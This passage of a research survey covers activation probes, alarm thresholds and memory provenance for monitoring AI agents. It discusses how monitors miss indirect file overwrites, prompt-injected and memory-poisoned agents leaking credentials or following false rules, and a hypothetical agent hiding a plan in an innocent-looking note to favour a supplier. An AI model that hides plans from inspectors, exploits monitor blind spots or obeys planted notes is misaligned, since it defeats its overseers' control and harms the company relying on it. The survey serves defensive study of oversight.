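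The agent writes a short thought before each action, and the replay keeps those thoughts. After the first action, both histories therefore contain text that the agent wrote with the plan in its context, so some of the plan may have returned to the history that was supposed to lack it. The histories also differ in length. For both reasons, the results don't establish that the model forgets its plan within one step. Mehta and Datta therefore say that the contrast measures sensitivity to keeping the whole exchange about the plan, which is broader than the plan's content. They also excluded an earlier set of question-answering results because the replayed text had included the plan.

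In a small exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it acts, the contrast grew over the run to about 0.13 rather than fading.

A separate experiment shows why a low contrast doesn't make old text safe to delete. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of runs with its full history, but 22.0% when the scaffold kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages. It completed 20.7% when the scaffold also kept the plan. The agent evidently needed other parts of the history, such as what it had already observed. The deletion also changed the context's length, and Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so the comparison can't establish which parts mattered most.

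### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe trained at one point in a run may not mean the same thing later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then measured how well it separated the answers as a conversation went on:

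$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^+$ is the true answer and $a_i^-$ the false one. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate false answers as more factual than true ones.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it a few wrong answers reversed the original probe's margin, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually presents itself as a god. The retrained probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

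The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The reversal may therefore reflect the role the model was playing. In another conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect.

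This is a problem for using such a probe as a lie detector throughout a long run. It also affects steering, since pushing along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one, so results from small models may overstate how stable probes are in larger ones. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, some chosen to be extreme, and didn't study agents using tools. A purchasing agent that reads invoices may never reverse what it represents as true, but its developers would still need to test the probe late in long runs.

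Accuracy can also fall because the outside state has changed. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock experiments, probe accuracy was 0.92 to 0.96 just after the text stated a lock's value, but 0.55 to 0.70 five turns later. The accuracy of a rule that repeated the last stated value also fell, so much of the drop probably came from outdated information and not from a shift in the direction.

### Actions that are readable in advance

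Probes have done much better at predicting an agent's next action. *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, a report by Sarfati from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether activations reveal that a programming agent is about to change an existing file. The agent used shell commands to work on real software bugs. After every command, software compared the project's files with a copy from the start of the run, which gave an exact label. In 300 runs, 546 of 7,914 commands changed or deleted an existing file.

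The probe used one vector, from the token that opens a tool call, before the model had written the tool's name or any of the command. Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a Python script was coming. On 350 commands from four projects left out of training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

An earlier attempt showed why the pairing mattered. In that attempt, the agent also had a special editing tool. The probe scored 0.981, but a prediction based only on which tool came next would have scored 0.959.

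On the 156 test commands that followed written reasoning, the activation probe scored 0.994. Claude Sonnet 5 and a word-count classifier, both reading only the reasoning, scored 0.893. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the probe caught 96.9% of overwrites, Claude 9.4% and the word-count classifier 14.1%. On the other 194 commands, where the model had written no reasoning, the probe still scored 0.978.

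This is one of the clearest advantages of activations over text in an agent, but the text monitors didn't receive the earlier conversation. In one run, the agent had announced the edit two turns before making it. A monitor with the full history might do much better.

The probe seems to detect an attempt to edit a file, while the file system determines whether the file changes. Most of the 11 overwrites that the probe missed were indirect, such as those made by running a script that the model had written several turns earlier. Most of the false alarms were attempted edits that failed. Sarfati recommends combining the probe with a snapshot of the files or write protection. The agent never disobeyed an instruction to leave files alone, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would detect forbidden edits.

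Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, gave text monitors more to work with. One agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. Another agent asks for it over as many as 20 rounds, and the first agent often refuses several times before giving in. Before each output from Qwen3-32B, Raghav used a probe on the last prompt token to predict whether that output would leak the secret. The comparison was always with calls from the same scenario and round:

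| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.98 |
| Word-count classifier trained on the same calls | 0.96 |
| Commercial text monitor with no training on these calls | 0.75 |

With a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of leaks, while the commercial monitor caught 26% at a similar false-positive rate. The word-count classifier's score shows that most of this advantage came from training on labeled examples, which text monitors can also use. The probe also flagged disclosures that the operator allowed, so it was detecting upcoming disclosures more than rule violations.

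Both warnings come late. Sixteen tokens before the tool call, the AUROC for file overwrites was only 0.77. Raghav's probe was modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether a run would ever contain one. A warning this late can still stop an action, but it gives an overseer little time to find out what led to it.

### Bad runs and hard tasks

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect trouble earlier, using a method that covers an agent's whole trajectory. After each step, they have the agent continue many times from that point to estimate how promising its position is. A statistical procedure called conformal prediction then labels the step as successful or failing, with a limit on the error rate, and a probe learns to predict the label from activations. In a Llama-2-7B agent trained for simulated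 household and science tasks, linear probes could separate the two kinds of step. Preliminary steering experiments also improved the agent's performance.

A probe can predict failure well just by detecting which tasks are difficult. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Its AUROC within either task is 0.50, because it gives every attempt at that task the same score.

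Across large collections of agent runs, predictors with no information about the current run reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. Probes on activations were also weak at that stage. Prediction improved later, but stopping bad runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

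A warning that a task is hard can still help a company choose a stronger model or assign a person to it, but it doesn't show that this run has gone wrong. The probes from Kaur and colleagues would need the same comparison between attempts at one task before anyone could rely on them to stop a run.

### Turning scores into alarms

To act on a score, an overseer has to choose a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. In one experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B agent read tool results containing prompt injections, and a monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's task. A probe on activations averaged over the request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once.

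AUROC counts every pair of harmful and harmless examples equally, but the threshold that meets a strict false-alarm limit depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores. Those examples can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all attacks.

False alarms also accumulate during a run. If each of $n$ harmless steps has an independent probability $p$ of setting off an alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

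$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each harmless step has a $p = 0.05$ chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps and over 99% over 100. Sarfati's probe flagged about 2.5% of harmless commands in a sample from runs that allowed editing. At that rate, a run of 26 harmless commands, about the average length in that study, would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Raghav found that stopping an agent at any alarm would stop most harmless runs.

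Setting a threshold reliably also takes enough harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, Gao's method needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases, which is 59 for a limit of 5%. A web-agent test had only 23, so Gao set no threshold, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. And a threshold that works on one set of cases may not work on the next. In the prompt-injection test, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% with activations and 20.0% with activations and text combined.

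Gao also compared activation monitors with monitors that used the visible text. At the 5% limit, they caught the following shares of cases:

| What the monitor predicted | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request was high-stakes | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Whether a model would refuse a request | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent would carry out an injected task | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

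The activation monitor in the last row used only the final token of the request, so it differs from the one that caught nothing. Activations substantially improved the first two predictions, neither of which involved an agent's run. As Gao points out, these improvements reflect the limits of the particular text monitors, because activations add no information to the text they are computed from.

The agent result comes from one small model and a demanding test that counted ten attempts at each task as a single case. The test also had two fewer successful attacks than Gao planned. The result is good evidence that a probe's AUROC can mislead, but weak evidence that activation alarms can't work for agents.

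A company doesn't have to stop the agent at every alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes systems in which lightweight probes select interactions for a more resource-intensive review. A false alarm then leads to an extra review instead of an interrupted task, so the company can set a lower threshold and catch more attacks. Cases that score below the threshold still never reach the reviewer.

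## State carried between sessions in stored text

The probes and alarms in these experiments work during a run. When a session ends, its saved text and files remain, but its activations normally don't. So the purchasing agent starts Wednesday with the supplier note and the saved script result. Nothing else the network computed on Monday or Tuesday reaches Wednesday's forward passes.

### A secret word that nobody wrote down

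In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, used the game to test whether a model can retain private information from one turn to the next. Standard chat products discard the model's hidden reasoning after each reply, so on the next turn the model receives only the visible conversation.

When Google's Gemini 3 hosted a word-guessing game, the summary of its reasoning gave the secret word as "GALAXY". The player then asked whether the word had an A. In Gemini's next piece of reasoning, the word was "JUNGLE", and the model answered that there was no A.

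Baldelli and colleagues argue that no host of this kind can be reliable. Let $H$ be the conversation so far and $x$ the player's new message. The model draws its reply $y$ from

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H, x).$$

GALAXY and JUNGLE both fit a row of six blanks. The right answer to "Is there an A?" is yes for GALAXY and no for JUNGLE, but $H$ and $x$ are the same in both cases, so the model's reply probabilities are too. This assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model that always picked "planet" could get the word from its weights each turn and wouldn't need to store it.

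They then ran 50 games with each of four open models. After four turns they made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether the word was this or that candidate, using five words that fit the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed, rejected the rest and hadn't given the word away earlier. The pass rates, in percent, were:

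| What the model received each turn | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Conversation and the best of four existing memory systems | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversation and all earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Conversation and private notes, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The existing memory systems didn't help because they store what appears in the conversation, and the secret word never does. One had saved that the player wanted to guess the letter "h". The private notes contained the word, in a line such as "Secret word: planet". The notes worked less well in a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness. Qwen3 32B with notes passed that task at most 20% of the time, and it often failed because it gave the illness away.

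This result supports the argument for reading activations. Suppose the purchasing agent formed a plan on Monday to favor Supplier B against the company's interests. If it wrote nothing down, Wednesday's session has no record of the plan. If it hid the plan in an innocent-looking note, the network has to recover it from the note in forward passes that an inspector can record. If the model's weights lead it to form the same plan again, that also happens in Wednesday's passes. The plan can influence Wednesday's order only through Wednesday's activations, unless it is already running as code, like the Friday job.

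A system that saved activation vectors between sessions instead of text would be an exception, because it could keep results that the model never put into words. It would also remove the limit on opaque serial depth.

### One note with two possible histories

An agent has a saved note that says "Supplier B is preferred", and the manager who has to approve the payment wants to know why the note is there. On Monday, the user may have told the agent that the company prefers Supplier B. Or the user may have expressed no preference, and the agent may have inferred one from a supplier's email about discounts. The agent would save the same note in either case.

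If the rest of Wednesday's context is also the same, Wednesday's activations are identical in both versions, so no method of reading them can tell the versions apart. A probe might show that the model treats the note as an instruction from its user, but the model would be right to do so only in the first version.

The inspector can still estimate which version is more likely. Let $U$ mean that the user stated the preference, $I$ that the agent inferred it, and $n$ the text of the note. With the weights and the rest of the context fixed, $n$ determines the activations $A$, so they add nothing to what the note already reveals:

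$$P(U \mid A) = P(U \mid n) = \frac{P(n \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(n \mid U)\,P(U) + P(n \mid I)\,P(I)}.$$

Suppose 70% of the agent's supplier notes come from users and 30% from its own inferences, and it uses this wording equally often for both. Then the best estimate is a 70% chance that the user stated the preference. If the agent usually writes "User prefers" when a user has said so, the missing word "user" lowers that estimate, and anyone reading the note can see that it's missing.

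A defender can answer that the inspector should study Monday's activations, which is a good answer if someone has kept them, or kept Monday's exact context and the same weights. Monday's context contains either the user's statement or the email that the agent relied on, and the activations might show whether the model represented the preference as a fact or as its own guess. But the inspector must first find the session in which the agent wrote the note. If the agent merged it with other notes in later sessions, the inspector needs those sessions too. If an employee typed the note directly into the file, no forward pass produced it.

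The agent could also record the source in the note itself, but many memory systems do this badly. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, gave six memory systems 56 short histories that included corrections, rumors and mistaken statements by an assistant. One model then answered questions from what each system had kept. On questions about where information came from and whether it had been accepted, the model's accuracy ranged from 17.7% to 64.5% across the six systems, compared with 66.1% when it had the full history. With one system, Graphiti, accuracy was 96% on questions about earlier values but only 41.9% on questions about source and acceptance.

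The full-history score shows that these questions are hard even when nothing is missing. To separate this difficulty from the effect of missing text, Ding and Wu checked the wrong answers about sources by hand. Each system made between six and nine errors when the source was in the retrieved text. The number of errors where the source was absent varied much more, from 1 for Cognee to 20 for Mem0. Ding and Wu call these losses "unrecoverable by any reader", which would include a reader with access to activations. Some of the missing sources might still have been in the store but not retrieved.

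Part of the loss comes from how the systems update their notes. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, describes Mem0's source information as "lost on update" and says that Memobase deletes its sources. In their survey of tracing in agents, Wang and colleagues conclude that if a note has no record of its source, a later check can examine only the note's content. They also discuss security tools that track information through an agent while it runs, which can show how the agent is currently using a note but not how the note was created.

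### Notes that outlive the facts they record

A note with a reliable source can still go out of date. If Supplier B went bankrupt on Tuesday and nobody told the agent, its activations on Wednesday would be the same as if the supplier were doing well.

Even an agent that has received the news may not connect it with an old note. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says in one session that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second statement doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the week's commute should take the injury into account. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such cases and asked three questions about each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models they tested, got 55.2% right.

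When the new statement concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lived, Gemini recognized in 92% of cases that the old fact no longer held if asked directly, but it corrected the mistake in only 30% of cases if the question assumed the old fact was still true. Newer models may do better, but the memory software can also cause errors. When new information arrived, the memory system LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, which left old and new entries together in the store.

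If both entries reach the context, inspecting the network's internals can help explain which one the model relied on. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models and found that correct answers tended to come with relatively more attention from the question to the newer session, especially in the middle layers. They don't claim that the attention caused the correct answers. If only the old entry reaches the context, inspection can't reveal a conflict between the two entries.

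A programming agent's own work can make its notes outdated. In *MemTrace*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stored records of completed work, such as edits and test results, together with the files each record concerned. Of 9,226 records, 57.0% concerned at least one file that changed later in the same task. They estimate that after about 1,000 steps in the system's event log, there was a 50% chance that all of a record's files were unchanged.

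A changed file doesn't make a record false, since the edit may be unrelated to what the record describes. The records also come from single tasks in which the scaffold cleared and rebuilt the context, not from separate sessions. Still, the figures show how quickly stored text can need rechecking. If the model reads a note that a test passed, its activations may accurately show that it treats the test as passed, but only rerunning the test would show whether it still passes. *MemTrace* compares each record with the current files before returning it to the agent, and doesn't automatically reuse a record whose conditions have changed or that it can't verify.

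When an agent corrects one note, it may also need to correct others that it based on that note. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The agent should update the address and also reconsider its restaurant suggestions and its assumptions about the user's commute. Their system follows links from an outdated note to the notes that depend on it. Without this step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 in a test of 300 questions, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

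The test supplied the links in advance. A real agent would have to record them when it wrote each note, or somebody would have to reconstruct them later. If the agent noted from the supplier's email that Supplier B was cheap, and then noted that it therefore didn't need other quotes, correcting the first note would leave the second in place. Wednesday's activations could show that the model is following the second note, but not that this note came from the first, unless the context records that link.

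### Small edits that add up

Stored notes can together change how an agent behaves even when each one is true, current and harmless by itself. Over several months, the purchasing agent might save that the manager likes short answers, that Supplier B delivers on time, that an urgent order went through without a second quote, and that the manager complained about a delay. A reviewer might approve each of these notes, but together they could lead the agent to stop comparing suppliers.

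Suppose an agent's notes are edited 30 times, and each edit makes the agent two percentage points more likely to skip a comparison. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before would see 30 small changes, but the total increase is 60 points. The notes can also affect what the agent saves next. An agent that has begun to value speed may save more remarks about speed, and those remarks enter its later sessions.

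Tallam (2026) calls this "compositional drift" in *Layered Mutability*, which tests whether undoing a visible edit restores an agent's earlier behavior. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and had a text file describing it as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a decisive agent that gives few caveats. A user who wanted fast, confident answers then sent the agent five messages, which it could save to memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory.

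Another model scored the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to release a security patch that might break a customer's system. On a scale of 1 to 7 for decisiveness with few caveats, the average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited description and memory, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original description. The share of the change that remained was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

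The memory came from messages in which a user asked for speed and fewer caveats, so the agent may simply have been following those requests, which doesn't require anything hidden. The experiment had no control agent that received the same messages but kept its original description throughout, so it can't separate the effect of the messages on what the agent saved from any effect of the edited description.

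A second test ran ten tasks on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the original agent's answer. After Tallam restored the description but kept the memory, about 80% of the change remained in both models. Tallam acknowledges that the study had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory, and that almost any change to the context might alter the answers. The edited description also made answers shorter, which distorted a second measure based on counting changed characters.

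The memory in this test was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam wrote beforehand. The edited description didn't influence them, so they couldn't have carried its effect forward. The test mainly shows that adding 50 unrelated items to a prompt changes a model's answers. Neither experiment studied a long series of small edits, so compositional drift is a plausible risk that still needs a proper test.

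Tallam also explains that the missing condition, restoring the description and clearing the memory, would give the models exactly the input they had at the start, because they keep nothing between calls. Any lasting change must therefore be in stored text, where someone can read or delete it. Reading it may not be enough to predict its effect, though, because that depends on how the model combines the notes.

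Activations may help here, because if an inspector had a probe for the model's readiness to order without comparing suppliers, its readings might rise over the months even though no single note looked important. The inspector would need baseline readings from early sessions and would have to check that the probe still worked on later, longer contexts. They would also need a separate test to measure how much each note contributed.

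### Who holds the notes and who can read the activations

An inspector who wants to explain Wednesday's order needs both the activations and the history of the notes, and different parties often hold them. With Anthropic's memory tool, for example, the customer's application stores the notes, while Anthropic holds the weights. The customer can look up earlier versions of a note if its software kept them, but can't run a probe on the model. Anthropic could study how the model processed the note, but Wednesday's request doesn't include the notes the customer's software left out or a record of who edited the file. If a separate company hosts the memory, the customer may not have the full history either.

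To find out whether the agent inferred the preference for Supplier B, the customer would have to locate Monday's session in its logs and give the provider the exact context, including a supplier's private email. The provider would then have to rerun the model version the agent used that day on that context. If the customer's software kept only the finished note, the customer has nothing to send. A company that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to give the context to a provider, but it still has to save Monday's context before anyone knows the note will matter.

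## Tracing a stored memory's effect on later sessions

Suppose the company has kept the exact context of every call and every version of every note from the week, and still has access to the model's weights. The manager can then find out in which session the agent wrote "Supplier B is preferred" and what it had read when it did. But the agent might have ordered from Supplier B without the note, so the manager still doesn't know whether the note made any difference.

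### From writing a note to acting on it

A note has to get through several steps before it can affect a later order:

1. The agent, a person or memory software writes the note.
2. The store keeps it, so no update deletes or overwrites it.
3. Software retrieves it and puts it in the context of a later call.
4. The network reads its tokens in a forward pass.
5. The model uses it, so that the output depends on it.
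6. The agent may rewrite it, or save a new note that draws on it, and the steps begin again.

An agent can still answer fluently after a failure at any step. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at the second step, in which the smallest Qwen3 model overwrote a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. A larger version kept the fact. Ding and Wu tested six memory systems, whose overall accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 88.4%, compared with 88.8% with the full history. The same model answered the questions every time, so most of that spread must come from what the systems kept and retrieved.

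### The size of an effect

The effect of a note on an action is the difference between the probability of the action with the note and without it:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{order from B} \mid \text{note present}) - P(\text{order from B} \mid \text{note removed}).$$

"Removed" means that someone deletes the note and changes nothing else. Comparing past sessions that had the note with past sessions that didn't could be misleading. If Supplier B is usually cheaper, the agent may save notes favoring Supplier B and also order from it more often, even if the notes don't affect the orders.

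In an invented example, the company restores the state at the start of Wednesday's session and runs the agent 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. The agent orders from Supplier B 82 times with the note and 31 times without it, so the estimated effect is 51 percentage points. With this many runs, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way.

Even an exact figure wouldn't settle whether Wednesday's actual order depended on the note, since the agent sometimes chose B without it. Each run with the note could in principle be paired with a run without it that used the same random draws. Only 31 of the runs without the note chose B, so at least 51 of the 82 orders from B would be paired with a run that chose another supplier. The most that could be paired this way is 69, because only 69 runs without the note chose another supplier. The chance that the note made the difference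 to any one order from B is therefore between 62% and 84%.

The result also depends on what replaces the note. Deleting it makes the context shorter, which could change the agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to suppliers. Substituting an unrelated note of the same length avoids that problem. Changing the original note to "Supplier A is preferred" instead measures how much the choice depends on which supplier the note names.

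### Notes that hide each other's effects

Suppose the agent has also saved a second note, "Use B for brake pads." These numbers are invented too:

| Notes in the context | Orders from B in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 82 |
| Only "Supplier B is preferred" | 80 |
| Only "Use B for brake pads" | 81 |
| Neither | 31 |

Removing either note alone changes the total by one or two orders, which is well within chance variation, while removing both changes it by 51. Either note can produce the effect without the other, which philosophers call overdetermination. The same was true of the supplier note and the script's saved result.

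One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a note's effect over every possible sequence of adding the notes. The first note adds 49 orders if it comes before the second and 1 if it comes after, an average of 25. The second adds 50 or 2, an average of 26, so the two averages account for all 51 orders. A full calculation needs runs with every combination of notes, which is 32 for five notes and more than a million for 20.

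A note can also affect later sessions by leading the agent to write another note. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent reads "Supplier B is preferred" and saves "No other quotes needed for brake pads." In another set of invented runs, removing only the first note on Wednesday lowers the number of orders from 82 to 79. Rerunning both days without the first note lowers it to 31, because the agent never writes the second. The first note therefore accounts for 51 orders, 48 of them through the second note, so deleting only the first note after the second has been saved would prevent few orders.

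Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, found both patterns in an agent that searches Wikipedia. They deleted one document at a time from what the agent had read and reran the rest of the search. In one case, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named Linda Lingle without giving her party, but the agent used her name in its next search and found the answer. Deleting a later passage about her party made no difference, because the agent had already read that she was the first Republican governor since 1962.

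Across 23,322 deletions, 35.7% of the documents helped the search even though they didn't help a model that read them alone with the question. This is almost the same as the 35.6% we would expect if the two measures were unrelated, since 36.9% of the documents helped the search and only 3.3% helped a model that read them alone. Deleting a document also improved the final answer very slightly on average, and the agent's runs weren't perfectly repeatable, so some documents may have seemed to help only because removing them sent the search down a different path.

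The evidence on how documents help is stronger. Names that distinguished relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents.

### What logs can establish

A provenance log records which call wrote each note, how later calls changed it, and which sessions received it. If a complete log contains no path from a note to an order, the note can't have affected that order, but a path shows only that the note may have.

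In their survey of tracing, Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. A false note can cause an order without being a good reason for it. A log that records only influence would list a forged email and a signed contract the same way. None of the benchmarks in their catalog tests the whole chain of records.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tried to judge from logs alone whether an agent used its memories. The logs recorded the exact text that reached the agent's model, since a memory system may cut a note short or show only a preview. A second model compared each memory with what the agent could already read, and followed the agent's later actions to the end of the run. This second model could credit the memory for an action only if the action used something specific that the agent had no other source for, or if the agent named the memory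 or changed direction because of it. Software checked that the second model had read all the steps it cited.

They applied this method to 8,000 runs on software bugs, using three memory systems in four configurations. The agents fixed between 72.7% and 73.4% of the bugs, compared with 73.0% without memory. Going by these results alone, the memories did nothing. The logs gave more detail:

- On average, between 71.5% and 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant to the task, depending on the system.
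- The agents left between 51.3% and 79.7% of the relevant entries unused.
- They acted on 714 entries. Of these, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and the effect of the other 213 was unclear.

When an agent acted on an entry, about half the time it first did so at a later step than the one where the entry arrived. A test that checked only the next action would have missed these cases. Final success was also a poor guide to whether a memory had helped. Of the 383 runs with a helpful memory, 89 failed. In one successful run, the agent went to the wrong part of the program because of a memory about a different bug, but recovered after a test showed the mistake.

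Most of the differences in outcome had no visible connection to memory. In 71 runs, an agent with memory fixed a bug that all four runs without memory had failed to fix, but in 64 of these the agent hadn't acted on any memory. Chance is a likely explanation, because the runs without memory also differed a lot from one another.

Xu and colleagues describe their results as observations of what happened, not estimates of what would have happened without the memories. The second model also had the correct fix for each bug, which an inspector usually wouldn't have. Its strict rule for crediting a memory could miss one that nudged many small choices, as the professor's hint did in the reasoning experiments by Macar and colleagues.

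### Replaying a session with one note changed

Counterfactual replay directly tests a stored memory's effect. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's saved state just before an action and continues from there twice, once with the original memories and once with one memory rewritten to remove a suspect instruction but keep its harmless facts. Both runs use the same model, settings, random seed, tool state and environment snapshot.

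In one of their examples, an airline-booking agent retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious on several measures of its text but was harmless. Another looked routine but contained a false payment address, and the agent sent the user's credentials there. Rewriting the routine-looking memory prevented the leak, while rewriting the suspicious-looking one did not. A reader, or a classifier trained on suspicious text, could easily have flagged the harmless memory instead.

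Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and take a majority vote on whether the rewrite changed the action, stopped an attack, stopped a rule violation or rescued the task. This reduces noise but hides weaker effects. If rewriting a memory changes the action 30% of the time, the majority vote will show a change in only about 22% of cases. Rewriting one memory at a time also misses cases where either of two memories is enough to cause the action, so two memories with the same false address could both appear harmless.

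Replaying a step with five memories takes five extra continuations, each running to the end of the task. That is too slow for an agent at work, so Pan and colleagues trained a model to predict the replay results from the context before the action. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94, depending on the test and the agent. The model can give a useful warning, but an investigator who needs the cause of a particular order should still run the replay.

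A replay can start where the item being removed first appears. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), a paper on removing information from running agents, proves that the original run and the run without the item are identical until that point. It also shows that the set of later steps the item could have influenced can only grow. To measure a note's total effect, the company would therefore have to start from Monday, when the agent wrote it, and rerun every later session the note could have reached.

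Comparing the outputs also takes care, because two answers can differ in quality by chance. *ConMem* (2026) generates one answer with a memory and one without it. A judge compares their quality without knowing which is which, and the paper separately assesses whether the memory caused the difference.

### Matched runs with wrong notes

Replaying Wednesday's session measures the effect of one note in one setting. To find out how agents generally treat a certain kind of note, researchers run many tasks in matched pairs. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) had web agents attempt each task twice from the same starting state, first without a note and then with one. Some notes gave correct advice, some gave plausible but wrong advice, and others concerned a different task on the same website. This design compares only the agents' actions and final results, so it can be used even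 when two runs reach different pages and their activations become hard to compare.

The agents always picked the most probable token, so a difference between paired runs should come from the note. The first test used 77 tasks and five models. Another model judged whether the agent's first action followed the wrong advice. The success rates below cover only the tasks where it did:

| Model | Followed the wrong note | Success without the note | Success with the note |
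|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

The models followed wrong notes at similar rates, but success rates fell most for the two most successful models, and only those drops were statistically clear. This is partly because a model that succeeds 23% of the time can't lose more than 23 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B also lost a larger share of its successes (about half) than Gemma-4-E4B did (about a tenth).

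Chen and colleagues chose these 77 tasks because notes changed the result for at least one Qwen model, which probably inflates the effects. They therefore built a second test of 231 tasks without selecting on results. In that test, wrong notes lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 points, and correct notes raised it by 25 to 31. Notes about another task changed it by less than 3 points, so the harm came from the wrong notes' content rather than the extra text.

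Qwen3.5-27B did worse when a wrong note stayed in its context at every step than when the note appeared only at the first. After a wrong note led either Qwen model off the path it took without the note, the model returned to that path in only 7% to 15% of runs, compared with 27% to 42% for correct notes. An inspector who examined only the first action would miss part of the effect. The tests covered only web browsing. Programming agents may recover more often because they get clearer error messages.

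Chen and colleagues put the notes straight into the context, which skips writing, keeping and retrieving them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) included these steps in *MemHarmBench*. In a first session, an agent came across a false rule from someone with no authority to set it. The researchers checked whether the rule had entered the agent's memory, removed its source, and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. In one example, the agent completed a routine expense summary but named the wrong company as the recipient.

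In the main experiment, agents that had kept a false rule from outside material followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the agent and model. In about 56%, the agent followed the rule, finished the task and did nothing else that looked unusual. A company that checked only for failed tasks and odd behavior would miss these cases. Wang and colleagues caution that these rates don't isolate the effect of memory, because they include only runs where the agent kept the rule and because some agents carried over other saved files.

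A smaller experiment with 240 matched cases comes closer to isolating it. Only the agent's memory carried over to the second session. The agent made the choice that the false rule called for in 40.0% of cases when the first session had contained the rule and in 2.5% when it hadn't, an effect of 37.5 points. The rule was in memory in 126 of the 240 cases, and the agent followed it in 90 of those. It also made the same choice in 6 of the 114 cases where the check hadn't found the rule. The overall rate is therefore

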